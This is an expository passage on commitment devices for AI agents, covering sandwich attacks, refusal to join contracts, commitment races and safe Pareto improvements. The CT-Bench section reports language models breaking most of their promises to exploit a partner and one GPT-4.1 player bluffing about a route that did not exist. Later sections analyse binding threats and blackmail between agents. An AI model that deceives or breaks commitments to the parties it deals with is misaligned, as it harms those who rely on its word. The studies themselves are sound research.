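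One way to make this profit is a sandwich attack. Suppose an automated market holds 100 tokens and 10,000 dollars, and sets its prices so that the two numbers always multiply to 1,000,000. Ignoring fees, a trader who spends 1,000 dollars gets 9.1 tokens. But if an attacker sees the order coming and spends 1,000 dollars first, the price rises and the trader gets only 7.6. The attacker then sells its 9.1 tokens for about 1,180 dollars, a profit of 180. The market's code has worked exactly as written, but it does not control who trades first.

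A trader described this weakness on Reddit in August 2014, about a year before the blockchain Ethereum launched, according to *SoK* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026). Yet *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that the classical rules by which a blockchain's computers reach agreement do little to ensure that transactions are ordered fairly.

Operators have since added protections, such as private channels that hide a trade until it takes effect. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) searched six blockchains, over the three years to June 2026, for sandwich attacks on trades that were meant to be protected.

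| Blockchain | Attacks found | Attackers' profit after fees |
|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | $345.2 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | $254,566 |
| Base | 1,889 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum | 0 | 0 |
| Monad | 0 | 0 |

These counts include only programs that attacked at least 100 times. The weak points differed between blockchains and sometimes changed. On Solana, the evidence at first pointed to some of the computers that process transactions, but from 2025 mainly to the applications people used for trading. Protecting one stage of a trade was of limited use when information could leak at another.

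Some protections seem to work well. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found no sustained or economically meaningful sandwich attacks on major networks that are built on top of Ethereum and keep pending trades private. The small profits on Base, one such network, fit that result. The zeros for Arbitrum and Monad are harder to interpret, because Arbitrum's protection resembles Base's, and Monad's resembles Solana's but had been running for less than a year. Heimbach and colleagues caution that their counts show what attackers do today, not what attackers could do.

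Sun and colleagues also criticised devices that let agents act freely and penalise breaches afterwards. In 2023 these were more common than devices that prove correct behaviour cryptographically, partly because such proofs made even small neural networks run 10 to 20 times slower. Penalties fail when a breach occasionally pays far more than the collateral is worth. Sun and colleagues cite an attack that exploited this kind of imbalance and caused a $20 million loss.

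## What happens when an agent refuses to join the agreement?

An agent that never signed a contract isn't bound by it, so it can avoid the terms without using a second account or exploiting a flaw in the code. A commitment device also cannot take collateral from an agent that has posted none. The harm a refusal does depends on what the refuser gets instead, and it changes a great deal when a third agent is present.

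### Refusal between two agents

In the dataset swap, a refusal leaves each agent with 1 instead of 2, so B refuses only if it has a better outside option.

Suppose a third party offers B 1.5 points to keep its dataset exclusive. B can now get 2.5 without A, so it turns the contract down. But the two agents have 4 points between them if they swap and only 3.5 if they don't, so A can still persuade B to sign by offering it 0.6 points. B then ends with 2.6 and A with 1.4. If the third party offered 2.5 points instead, B would be right to refuse, because the agents would have 4.5 points between them without the swap and only 4 with it.

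If A signs first, its commitment should take effect only once B has also signed. If B refuses, A then gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

Two agents that decide at the same time may still both refuse because each expects the other to. This equilibrium is fragile if signing is free, since signing can't hurt an agent and might help it. But if signing carries a fee of even 0.05 points, an agent that expects the other to refuse does strictly better by refusing too.

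Letting the agents decide in turn removes the problem. Once A has signed, B gets 2 by signing and 1 by refusing, so it signs. A can foresee this, so it signs first. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), an earlier version of the work on formal contracts, all agents vote at once and each has a veto, but the proof treats every vote as if it alone decided the outcome.

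### Why a third agent makes refusal pay

Now suppose that A, B and C each have 1 token and can put it into a pool. The pool doubles and is split equally among all three, even any that put in nothing. A contract requires its signers to contribute if doing so together would leave them better off. A single signer would get back only 2/3 of a token, so it doesn't contribute.

| Agents that sign | Each signer gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
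|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | – | 6 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 7/3 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 3 |

If A and B sign, C stays out, because joining them would give it 2, while staying out gives it 7/3: it keeps its own token and still collects a third of the pool. A and B have no reason to leave, since either would drop from 4/3 to 1. C therefore earns more than A or B by refusing, and even with perfect enforcement the agents' total is one point below the best possible.

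Having the agents decide in turn solved the two-agent case, but with three agents it rewards whoever goes first. If A publicly refuses and can't reverse its decision, B and C get 4/3 each by signing or 1 each by not signing. They therefore sign, and A gets 7/3.

If the three agents decide simultaneously, each wants to be the only one to stay out, but none wants the deal to collapse. In one equilibrium, each signs with probability 2/3. All three then sign about 30% of the time, exactly two sign 44% of the time, and there is no deal the remaining 26% of the time. Each agent averages about 1.59 points.

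Economists have debated this difficulty in connection with the Coase theorem, the claim that people will reach an efficient outcome if they can make voluntary agreements and enforce them at no cost. Dixit and Olson (1997) objected in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that people must also be free to decide whether to bargain at all. In their model, people first decide whether to participate, and then only the participants bargain over a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. The outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium.

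When Hong and Lim (2016) ran the game as an experiment with people, the results fell short of full efficiency, but by somewhat less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, particularly in larger groups.

### What the others can do about a refuser

Suppose C has refused. A and B have four possible responses.

| Response of A and B | C gets | A and B each get | Would they carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
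| Keep their own tokens | 1 | 1 | No, since going ahead gives them 4/3 |
| Go ahead without C | 7/3 | 4/3 | Yes |
| Go ahead and share the pool only between themselves | 1 | 2 | Yes, if they can keep C out |
| Pay C half a point to join | 5/2 | 7/4 | Yes |

The default is the move they would make with no contract, which is to keep their tokens. In the dataset swap, A can credibly respond to a refusal with the default, because holding back is A's best move anyway. With three agents, the default is not a credible response to C's refusal, because A and B would be giving up a profitable deal just to punish C.

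The agents could try to make the threat credible with a rule that the deal is off unless all of them sign. If the rule held, C would end with 1 by refusing and 2 by signing, so it would sign. But if C refuses anyway, A and B gain by dropping the rule and signing a new contract with each other. If C expects them to do that, the rule does not deter it from refusing. Software could lock A's and B's tokens until C signs, but this fails if A and B can cancel the lock by agreement, because both will want to cancel it once C refuses. The software also has to control every token they could use, which is the coverage problem again.

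**Going ahead without C** needs no commitment, and C refuses in the first place because it expects this response.

Excluding C works well here because points in a pool are used up when they are shared. A and B lose by letting C in, so their threat to keep it out is credible. The threat is less credible for many other things that agents might build together, such as a dataset or a piece of software, because sharing with one more user costs almost nothing and the owners can profit by selling access later.

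Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, illustrate this with two families on an island that has no electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family. A cheaper one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If the families buy the good cable together, they gain 16, or 8 each. Suppose instead that one family refuses to pay. The other can buy a cable alone and later sell access for half of what it is worth to the refuser:

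- With the good cable, the buyer ends with 24 − 32 + 12 = 4.
- With the cheap cable, it ends with 20 − 25 + 10 = 5.

The buyer therefore chooses the cheap cable, which gives the refuser 10 instead of the 8 it would have gained by joining. The buyer could threaten never to sell access, but once the cable is in place, carrying out the threat would cost the buyer 10.

Ellingsen and Paltseva extend this to larger groups, in which the members of a club pay to build something and then sell access to outsiders. Suppose there are ten players, an outsider keeps 60% of what access is worth to it, and fixed costs are negligible. By their formula, seven players join, and the quality of what they build is 18% lower than if all ten had joined. Fewer players join when outsiders have more bargaining power in the later sale.

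A player gains by refusing in these examples because one player's contribution can replace another's. Ellingsen and Paltseva contrast this with an old example of a beekeeper and an apple farmer. The bees and the orchard help each other, so neither owner gains by staying out of negotiations. The dataset swap is closer to the beekeeper example, because nobody else can supply B's data.

The island example also depends on the assumption that a family that refuses to negotiate cannot make its own offer, which Ellingsen and Paltseva call debatable. Their *Confining the Coase Theorem* uses a different model of negotiation, in which outcomes are efficient whenever there are only two players. With more than two, voluntary participation can still lead to too little of a public good.

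A and B can compensate C for joining because C's token adds 1 point to the total. C loses 1/3 of a point by joining, while A and B gain 2/3 each, so if A and B together give C half a point, all three are better off. But C then gets 2.5 points while A and B get 1.75 each, so next time each agent will want to be the one that has to be persuaded.

The remaining option is compulsion, and Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion that restores efficiency. Paltseva and Ellingsen suggest that free-riding stops when individuals do not own all their actions, for example because a group owns the assets they need. For AI agents, a platform could own the shared data and admit only agents that accept its terms. A principal could still refuse at this earlier stage by keeping its agent off the platform, but the agent would then get none of the data.

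### Agents that negotiate their own contracts

An agent that can manage without an agreement should ask for more before signing one. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* uses a board game called CT-Bench to test whether language models do this.

Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite one. Each move uses up a chip of the same colour as the square. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips for the goal and the start. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for every chip it has left; otherwise it gets nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so a player that takes it using only its own chips scores 70.

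| Type of board | Number of boards | Who needs the other's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | Neither player |
| Mutually dependent | 20 | Each player needs exactly two |
| Asymmetric | 40 | Blue needs at least one, Red needs none |

In the main version of the game, players cannot give each other chips directly. They can only promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, and they can break these promises. The researchers had six models each play against a copy of itself, and told every player to be selfish and to cooperate only if the player itself would strictly benefit.

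They then let the players negotiate a contract before the game, for up to eight turns. It could take one of three forms:

- A **tile contract** lists the squares that each player will pay for. Software makes the payments, and a player that cannot pay scores 0 for the whole game.
- A **natural-language contract** covers the same ground, but nobody turns it into code. At each move, a judge model rereads the negotiation and decides whether the move is covered.
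- A **points contract** has a player hand over up to 20 points if it reaches the goal.

The table shows how often players broke their promises without a contract, and how the tile contract changed results across all boards.

| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Both players finish without a contract | Both finish with the tile contract available | Tile contracts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
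| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 86% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 76% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 44% | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 71% | 69% | 91% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 26% | 68% | 82% |

Players broke some promises only because they had run out of chips. The three models that finished together least often gained the most from the tile contract, and the other three gained little or nothing.

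Refusals were fairly rare, with the models reaching agreement 86% of the time across all three kinds of contract. Haiku did so only 67% of the time but almost always kept its promises, so willingness to sign was a poor predictor of reliability.

How the contract was written also mattered. On mutually dependent boards, both players finished 79% of the time with tile contracts, 61% with no contract and only 46% with natural-language contracts. The judge made only 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves, so its errors don't explain the difference. The players needed four squares between them, but both kinds of contract covered only about 2.6 per game, so players had to arrange the rest during play. Those with natural-language contracts made fewer such arrangements, and they cited the contract in 94% of their refusals, compared with 74% under tile contracts. An incomplete agreement can therefore lead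 to worse results than no agreement if agents treat it as complete.

On asymmetric boards, the tile contract raised Blue's average score by 68%, but Red, which could reach the goal alone, had no statistically significant gain. This is largely because 49% of the tile contracts on these boards were even exchanges, which leave Red where it started. Red loses a chip, worth 5 points, for each of Blue's moves it covers, and saves a chip for each of its own moves that Blue covers. The researchers suggest that the models failed to work out which routes a better contract would open up, and settled for even exchanges instead.

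Red drove harder bargains when the contract was about points. On asymmetric boards, 39% of points contracts promised points to only one player. One GPT-4.1 player demanded 20 points for its help and settled for 18, promising nothing in return. Red did best with take-it-or-leave-it offers, which earned it a net 7.4 points on average. It also did better when it could see how much Blue needed its help. GPT-4.1, playing Red, negotiated a net 12.9 points when each player could see the other's position and chips, and 5.1 when neither could.

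Even so, both players beat what they could have scored alone on only 10% of asymmetric boards with points contracts, 6% with tile contracts, and none without a contract. Red often signed deals it had little reason to sign. A more capable Red might refuse more of them or demand more in return for its help, and Blue would then lose part of its 68%.

In a smaller test, the researchers paired different models on mutually dependent boards. When Qwen3-30B moved first without a contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises to GPT-4.1. It used GPT-4.1's chips to reach the goal, then stopped helping, averaging 51.5 points to GPT-4.1's 3.2. When GPT-4.1 moved first, Qwen3-30B rejected trades that would have helped it, and GPT-4.1 scored nothing. With tile contracts, GPT-4.1 averaged 54.0 points when it moved first and 48.5 when it moved second.

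### When joining has a cost

CT-Bench players could negotiate for free, but real agreements take time, fees and collateral. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) examines when agents will accept these burdens. In its evolutionary model, each player in a population follows a fixed strategy but tends to copy strategies that earn more than its own. Principals who switch to whichever agent has been most profitable would produce a similar process.

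Players meet in pairs to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Each payoff is 1 point lower than in the dataset swap. Before playing, each player decides whether to join an agreement to cooperate, which forms only if both join. A strategy specifies whether to join, what to do if the agreement forms, and what to do if it does not. An institution can spend a budget of u points per player on either rewarding those who keep the agreement or punishing those who break it.

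Either method can make compliance pay once u exceeds 1, which is the gain from defecting. They differ in their effect on players that refuse to join. In the terms of the dataset swap, suppose joining costs each player k. Two players that join and comply get 2 − k each under punishment, because nobody is punished, and 2 − k + u under rewards. A refuser gets 1. Joining is therefore worthwhile when

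k < 1 under punishment

k < 1 + u under rewards

A player that never joins the agreement can't be penalized, but the prospect of a reward gives it a reason to join. With a budget of 2, players will accept a joining cost of up to 3 points under rewards, compared with 1 point under punishment. In Han's simulations, rewards led to more cooperation than punishment in most cases, except when both the budget and the cost of joining were low.

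But someone has to fund these rewards. Han notes that they could be more expensive than penalties, because every player that complies receives a reward, while a penalty that works never has to be applied. In the dataset swap, each agent's reward has to exceed 1 point, but each agent gains only 1 point from cooperation, so the agents cannot fund the rewards from their gains. If they pay into a fund and get their money back for complying, the arrangement is an ordinary deposit, which again gives a refuser no reason to join.

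A cheaper option is to use part of the budget to pay anyone who joins. Han finds that this often raises cooperation, even though it leaves less money for enforcing the agreement. It helps most when the institution relies on punishment, and the best share to spend on these payments rises with the cost of joining. If the share is too large, players join for the payment and then defect, and the remaining budget is too small to stop them.

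Occasional mistakes about whether to join also helped slightly. When a mistake stopped an agreement from forming, players that cooperated only under an agreement did better than those that always cooperated. This favours the conditional commitment that protects A in the two-agent case.

### When agents can join and then leave

An agent may be more willing to sign if it knows it can leave. Song and Han (2025) add this option to the model in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*. Besides cooperating or defecting, a player can exit, which ends the interaction and gives both players the same payoff, between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. In the dataset swap, that payoff would be between 1 and 2 points.

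Free exit made players slightly more willing to join over a wide range of costs, but it did not make them cooperate, so a high sign-up rate would have been a misleading sign of success. Cooperation fell almost to zero as soon as joining had any cost, and most players left when the payoff for leaving was high.

Song and Han then tested two rules for rewarding players. The strict rule rewarded only players that joined and cooperated. The flexible rule rewarded any player that joined and did not defect, including those that exited. Under the strict rule, a reward of about 0.75 points was enough to make cooperation widespread when the payoff for exiting was low. The flexible rule also increased cooperation, but some players joined, left immediately and collected the reward.

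The strict rule was therefore better for cooperation, but it did not always give the population the higher total payoff. The flexible rule gave a higher total when exit had a high payoff and the budget was at most 0.5 points per player, because it let players take a good alternative. Sandholm and Lesser's levelled commitment contracts handle the same trade-off by penalising exit instead of rewarding it.

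Other studies find penalties more effective. Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, finds that some penalties that may or may not produce cooperation when everyone has to play will produce it when playing is optional. The results may differ from Han's because a player who stays out of Sasaki's game does not play at all, whereas a refuser in Han's model still plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and can defect without penalty. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* reports an experiment with people in which even fines too small to make cooperation profitable increased it significantly, while rewards alone had little effect.

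### What others can learn from a refusal

A refusal to join sometimes suggests that an agent plans to cheat, because an agent that means to keep its word may lose little by binding itself. Whether that inference is fair depends on why honest agents refuse and on how well the commitment device works.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 agents are honest and 20 would cheat if they could. Fees or collateral put off 10% of the honest agents, and fear of the penalty puts off half of the cheats. Then 18 agents refuse, and 8 of them are honest. A refusal therefore lowers the chance that an agent is honest from 80% to 44%, which is a reason for caution but not proof of bad intent. Now suppose the commitment device has a gap that the cheats know about. They have nothing to fear from signing, so only 10% of them refuse, the same share as among the honest agents. Of the 10 agents that refuse, 8 are honest,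 so the chance that an agent is honest stays at 80% after it refuses.

Signing an agreement is as ambiguous as refusing to, because an agent can sign and then defect. In Han's simulations, players that did this took over when the incentives to comply were too weak. Precise terms make a signature more informative. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* argues that legal commitments are more reliable signals than informal ones, partly because they define cooperation more clearly.

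Honest agents may also refuse for reasons other than cost. An agent may have a better offer, doubt that the other side is bound, or expect the device to fine it by mistake. With three or more agents, it may prefer to stay out while the others sign, even though it would have kept the contract if it had signed.

An agent that refuses may also be bluffing or confused. In one CT-Bench negotiation on a mutually dependent board, a GPT-4.1 player rejected an offer, saying it could reach the goal alone by a longer route, but no such route existed. The other player accepted the claim and improved its offer, and the two then signed an agreement.

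In a single dataset swap, A does not need to know which of these explains B's refusal, because without a contract A's best move is to hold back whether B is honest or dishonest. The reason matters when A is deciding whether to improve its offer, and for that decision A needs to know B's outside option more than B's character.

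## Can the power to commit make agreement harder?

If A might improve its offer after B refuses, B has a reason to make its refusal final. In the dataset swap, a contract raises the agents' total from 2 points to 4, and they can divide the extra 2 however they like. Suppose that before any talks B binds itself to reject every contract except one that gives B 2.9 points and A 1.1. Once A verifies this, its best choice is to sign, because refusing leaves it with 1. But A can bind itself in the same way, with the numbers reversed. If both do this, neither can sign the only contract the other will accept, and each ends with 1. They could have settled on 2 each if neither had been able to bind itself outside the contract.

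### Two demands for 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI, describes this danger in its April 2026 agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Suppose the resource is worth 10 points, and each agent can either lock in a demand for 6 or stay flexible. A flexible agent accepts 4 if the other has demanded 6, and two flexible agents get 5 each.

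| | B stays flexible | B demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **A demands 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. If B can see A's demand immediately, B takes 4 and none of the prize is wasted. But the agent that locks in first gets 2 points more than the other, so both hurry. Neither can verify the other's commitment instantly. Suppose each agent becomes ready to commit at a random moment in the same hour, and verification takes six minutes. Then 19% of the time both lock in before either sees the other's commitment, and the prize is lost. If verification takes one minute, this happens about 3% of the time. Faster verification helps much less if both agents rush to commit in the first second, because then even a one-second delay is too long. Verification that sometimes misses a commitment can cause the same loss.

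The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that it would be enough for each agent to promise to drop its demand if the other turns out to have made an incompatible one. An agent may expect others to exploit a demand it is willing to drop, and so keep its own unconditional. In the example, an unconditional demand gets 6 against a revocable one, two revocable demands end in an even split, and two unconditional demands destroy the prize. These payoffs match the table, so the agents face the same game one step earlier.

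### Promises to pay

A one-sided commitment can be a promise to pay rather than a demand. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, studied players who can make binding promises before a game starts to pay each other depending on what everyone does. They found that the outcome is not always efficient, even when the players know everything relevant and contracting costs nothing.

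A small change to the dataset swap shows how cooperation can fail. Suppose exclusive data is worth more, so that a lone defector ends with 3.5 points instead of 3.

1. Each agent promises to pay the other 1.6 points if the other sends its data. If B sends, A gets 2 by sending and 3.5 − 1.6 = 1.9 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 1.6 by sending and 1 by holding back. Sending is better either way, so both send and get 2 each.
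2. A now considers a different promise. It will return anything B pays it, which cancels B's promise, and it will pay B 1.2 points if B sends while A holds back.
3. Under this promise, A does best by holding back. It gets 2.3 instead of 2 if B sends, and 1 instead of 0 if B does not.
4. B can foresee this. It gets 1.2 by sending and 1 by holding back, so it sends.
5. A ends with 2.3 and B with 1.2.

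A has gained 0.3 points, B has lost 0.8, and B could have done the same to A. Dividing the gains differently doesn't help. Mutual cooperation yields 4 points in total, so at least one agent gets no more than 2 and would gain by changing its promise.

The trick pays whenever

lone defector's payoff + lone cooperator's payoff > payoff from mutual cooperation + payoff from mutual defection

In the original swap, both sides of this inequality equal 3, so the trick would leave A with slightly less than 2. Promises can therefore support cooperation there, but only if they are exactly 1 point each. An agent then earns the same whether it sends or holds back. If the promises are larger, each agent gains by reducing its own.

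An agent can also commit itself to an action by promising a payment. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken, in which the first player promises to pay the second 20 points if the first gives way while the second stands firm. The promised payment is so large that the first player will certainly stand firm, so the second gives way. The first player gets 2 points instead of 1 and never pays the 20, while their combined payoff falls from 3 to 2.

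### Giving the other side a say

A's trick in the dataset swap works only if B accepts the 1.2 points. In *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003), each player can bind itself in advance to accept or refuse payments. This makes no difference if B chooses which payments to accept regardless of what A has promised. B needs to commit to accepting A's payments only if A has made the promise they agreed on. If A then switches to the trick, B refuses the 1.2 points and holds back, and both end with 1.

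B's refusal must also be binding, because when the time comes, B would prefer 1.2 to 1. Yamada proves that with such conditional acceptance, two players can sustain any outcome with the highest possible total, as long as each gets at least what it would get in some equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises. A contract that takes effect only once everyone has signed requires this consent from the start.

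Geffner and colleagues keep the promises one-sided but let each player add only a small amount to its promises in each round. The additions are public and binding, and another round follows only if all players agree.

Suppose the limit in the modified swap is 0.1 points. In each round, both agents promise to destroy another 0.1 of their own points if they defect alone. After 16 rounds, a lone defector would keep 1.9 points, so each agent prefers to send if the other does. A's trick needs a promise of more than 1 point, which would take at least 11 rounds. B can end the process after the first unexpected promise and hold back, leaving A with 1 instead of 2.

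This scheme can reach any division of the highest total payoff that gives every player more than it had in the starting equilibrium, as long as small changes in the payoffs cannot destroy that equilibrium. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a player can destroy the starting equilibrium with any promise, however small. That player then gets at least 9 points, while the other drops from 5 to 2. The players must also agree on a division, which is another bargaining problem. Geffner and colleagues suggest setting a default in advance, such as an equal split of the gains.

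### Threats, mistakes and outsiders

Commitment also makes threats believable. Suppose B has A's data and could publish it, in which case A would lose 2 points and B would lose half a point. A can ignore the threat if B is free to change its mind, because B would lose by carrying it out. But if B binds itself to publish unless A gives it 1.5 points, A does better to comply. A could protect itself by binding itself first to refuse. If each commits before seeing what the other has done, though, B publishes and both lose points.

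Some binding demands are mistakes. Suppose A demands 6 of the 10 points because it believes B has no alternative, but somebody else has offered B 5. B leaves, and A gets nothing, even though it would have accepted 4.5. An exit clause would let A correct the error, but a demand that A can easily withdraw also puts less pressure on B.

Committing to be cooperative is also risky. If an agent has committed to signing any contract that beats its outside option, whoever makes the offer can keep nearly all the gain.

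Even when the agents reach an agreement, it may harm someone who had no say in it. Suppose two agents sell the same service, which costs each of them 4 euros to provide and is worth 10 to a buyer. Competition pushes the price towards 4. If the sellers bind themselves to charge 9, the buyer's gain falls from about 6 euros to 1. Weak enforcement would have protected the buyer, because either seller could have broken the agreement and undercut the other.

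### Safe Pareto improvements

One response to incompatible demands is to leave the demands alone and change what happens when they clash. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, study principals who let representatives play a game for them and cannot predict how the representatives will play. They call a change to the representatives' instructions safe if, for every principal,

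payoff with the new instructions ≥ payoff with the old ones

however the representatives would have played. Strictly, their definition also counts a change that leaves everyone exactly where they were.

In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a negotiator. Each negotiator can demand the desert or yield it, with or without an army. Being armed is better whatever the other side does, so both arm. If both then demand the desert, they go to war.

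The countries can instead tell their negotiators not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The negotiators then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But an unarmed clash does not harm the countries themselves.

| Negotiators' choices | Countries' payoffs under the old instructions | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
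|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each negotiator demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these probabilities, because the new instructions leave neither of them worse off in any row of the table.

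The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The negotiators never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options would not change how they play.
- They play two games with the same structure in the same way, even if the options have different names.
- The instructions are public and binding, and each country's new instructions apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed opponent.
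- The negotiators cannot make further commitments of their own, and, as Oesterheld and Conitzer add in the journal version, they have no interests that conflict with their instructions.

The conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption. It is plausible for a negotiator that looks only at payoffs, but a language model might well treat "war" and "a clash we have agreed to treat as war" differently.

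### Why agents might still refuse

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers agents that do form expectations about each other. The agents keep their original demands but settle on a fallback if those demands clash. Under certain assumptions about their beliefs, each agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely.

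For the 10-point prize, giving in to a demand for 6 leaves 4, so a fallback of 4 each would meet this standard. If the agents choose without seeing each other's move and have no fallback, each demands 6 with probability 20% in the symmetric equilibrium and averages 4.8 points. Adding the fallback raises the average to 4.96 if the agents keep demanding 6 with the same probability.

But the fallback also removes the risk of demanding 6. If the other agent demands 6, an agent now gets 4 whether it demands 6 or stays flexible. If the other agent is flexible, it gets 6 by demanding 6 and 5 by staying flexible. Both agents may therefore always demand 6 and end with 4 each, less than the 4.8 they averaged without the fallback. The fallback is a safe improvement only if the agents bargain as though they did not have it.

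The Center on Long-Term Risk is still working out how strict this condition needs to be. One version, participation independence, requires an agent to make the same demand as it would if the other side had refused the fallback. A stricter version, foreknowledge independence, requires it to make the same demand as it would if it had known about the refusal beforehand. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known beforehand that there would be no fallback.

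Either condition is hard to verify, because it concerns what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. A surrogate goal might make this easier. In the blackmail example, A could design its agent to care slightly more about preserving a worthless file than about keeping the data private. B then does better to threaten the file. If A's agent refuses to pay, B deletes the file and A loses nothing it values. B can check that the agent has this goal without knowing how it would have bargained otherwise. But surrogate goals may work only if A adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. An agent that sets its demands after learning that threats against it will be harmless has less reason to keep those demands modest.

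The results of DiGiovanni and colleagues depend on the assumptions that agents commit independently of each other and that no agent expects those who refuse the fallback to bargain harder against it. The agenda credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with noticing that one of the paper's algorithms offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but the centre has yet to confirm it formally. Agents may also insist on different improvements. Fallbacks of 6 and 4, or 4 and 6, are both better than losing the prize, but choosing between them brings back the original dispute. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, which lists its work through 2026 and its plans for 2027, an agent may also refuse a safe improvement to signal that it is aggressive.

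The agenda combines this theory with tests of whether current models endorse hasty, irreversible commitments, and with preparations for handing some of the research to AI. So far, the centre has found that models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe improvements, even when given substantial background material. It also worries that developers could accidentally rule out such improvements. For instance, a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal even when no human could be reached. The agenda suggests an exception for that case.

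## What can sustain cooperation when commitments do not bind?

Agents that expect to deal with each other again can cooperate without a commitment device. If agent B cheats today, agent A can refuse to deal with it tomorrow, and B may lose more than it gained by cheating. An agreement is self-enforcing if each side keeps it out of self-interest.

### When future deals are worth more than cheating

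Suppose A and B swap datasets repeatedly, with the usual payoffs, and after each swap there is a chance δ of another. Both follow a rule called a grim trigger: send until the other holds back once, then never send again. If both always send, each expects a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

If B holds back now, it gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later one, for a total of

3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Sending is at least as good for B as cheating when δ, the probability of another round, is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.8, there are four more rounds on average, so B gains 1 point immediately by cheating but loses an average of 4 points in later rounds.

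B may also send a subtly corrupted dataset, which A notices only with probability m. If A misses it, the swaps continue as before, so B loses its future gains only with probability m. The condition becomes

m × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which is the same as δ ≥ 1/(1 + m)

| Chance of another round | Further rounds expected | Share of defections A must detect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 80% | 4 | 25% |
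| 90% | 9 | 11% |

At δ = 0.8, the prospect of losing future business therefore deters B about as well as 4 points of collateral would, without anyone having to lock up money.

Under a grim trigger, a single false alarm ends cooperation permanently. If an honest delivery looks like a breach in 10% of rounds, each agent's expected total at δ = 0.8 falls from 10 points to about 8.6. Suspending trade for only a few rounds would reduce this loss but weaken deterrence.

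Repetition can sustain cooperation only if the agents don't know in advance which round is the last. If they did, neither would send in that round, so neither would have a reason to send in the round before, and so on back to the start. Even without a known end, both holding back in every round is still an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain.

### Agents that can change their names

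All this assumes that A can recognise B in the next round. Suppose there is a 40% chance that B's principal will replace B before then with an agent that has a clean record. The chance that B's record still matters in the next round is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is too low to sustain cooperation even if A detects every breach.

If B can change its name at will and others trust newcomers, B loses nothing by cheating. Others can respond by refusing to cooperate with any newcomer for its first two rounds. At δ = 0.8, an agent that cheats and returns under a new name would then gain 1 point and lose 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. But every honest newcomer also goes through those two rounds, and loses 1.8 of the 10 points it could have expected.

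Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem with easily replaced pseudonyms. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), they found that newcomers have to face distrust unless pseudonyms are free but irreplaceable, which standard cryptography can achieve. Someone still has to ensure that nobody gets two pseudonyms. For AI agents, it would make sense to give the single permanent identity to the principal. If a principal runs 100 copies under separate names, a copy that cheats puts only its own record at risk, but if the copies share a record, it puts the business of all 100 at risk.

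A blockchain address does not link an agent to the person or company that bears the consequences of its actions. Gatta and colleagues call that person or company the agent's economic identity and distinguish it from the agent's identity within a protocol. They also separate an agent's rating from the length of its record. An agent that cheats and keeps its name may get a worse rating but still have a long record. If it has to take a new name, it loses both, which is a stronger deterrent as long as rebuilding a record takes time.

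### Reputation in a live registry

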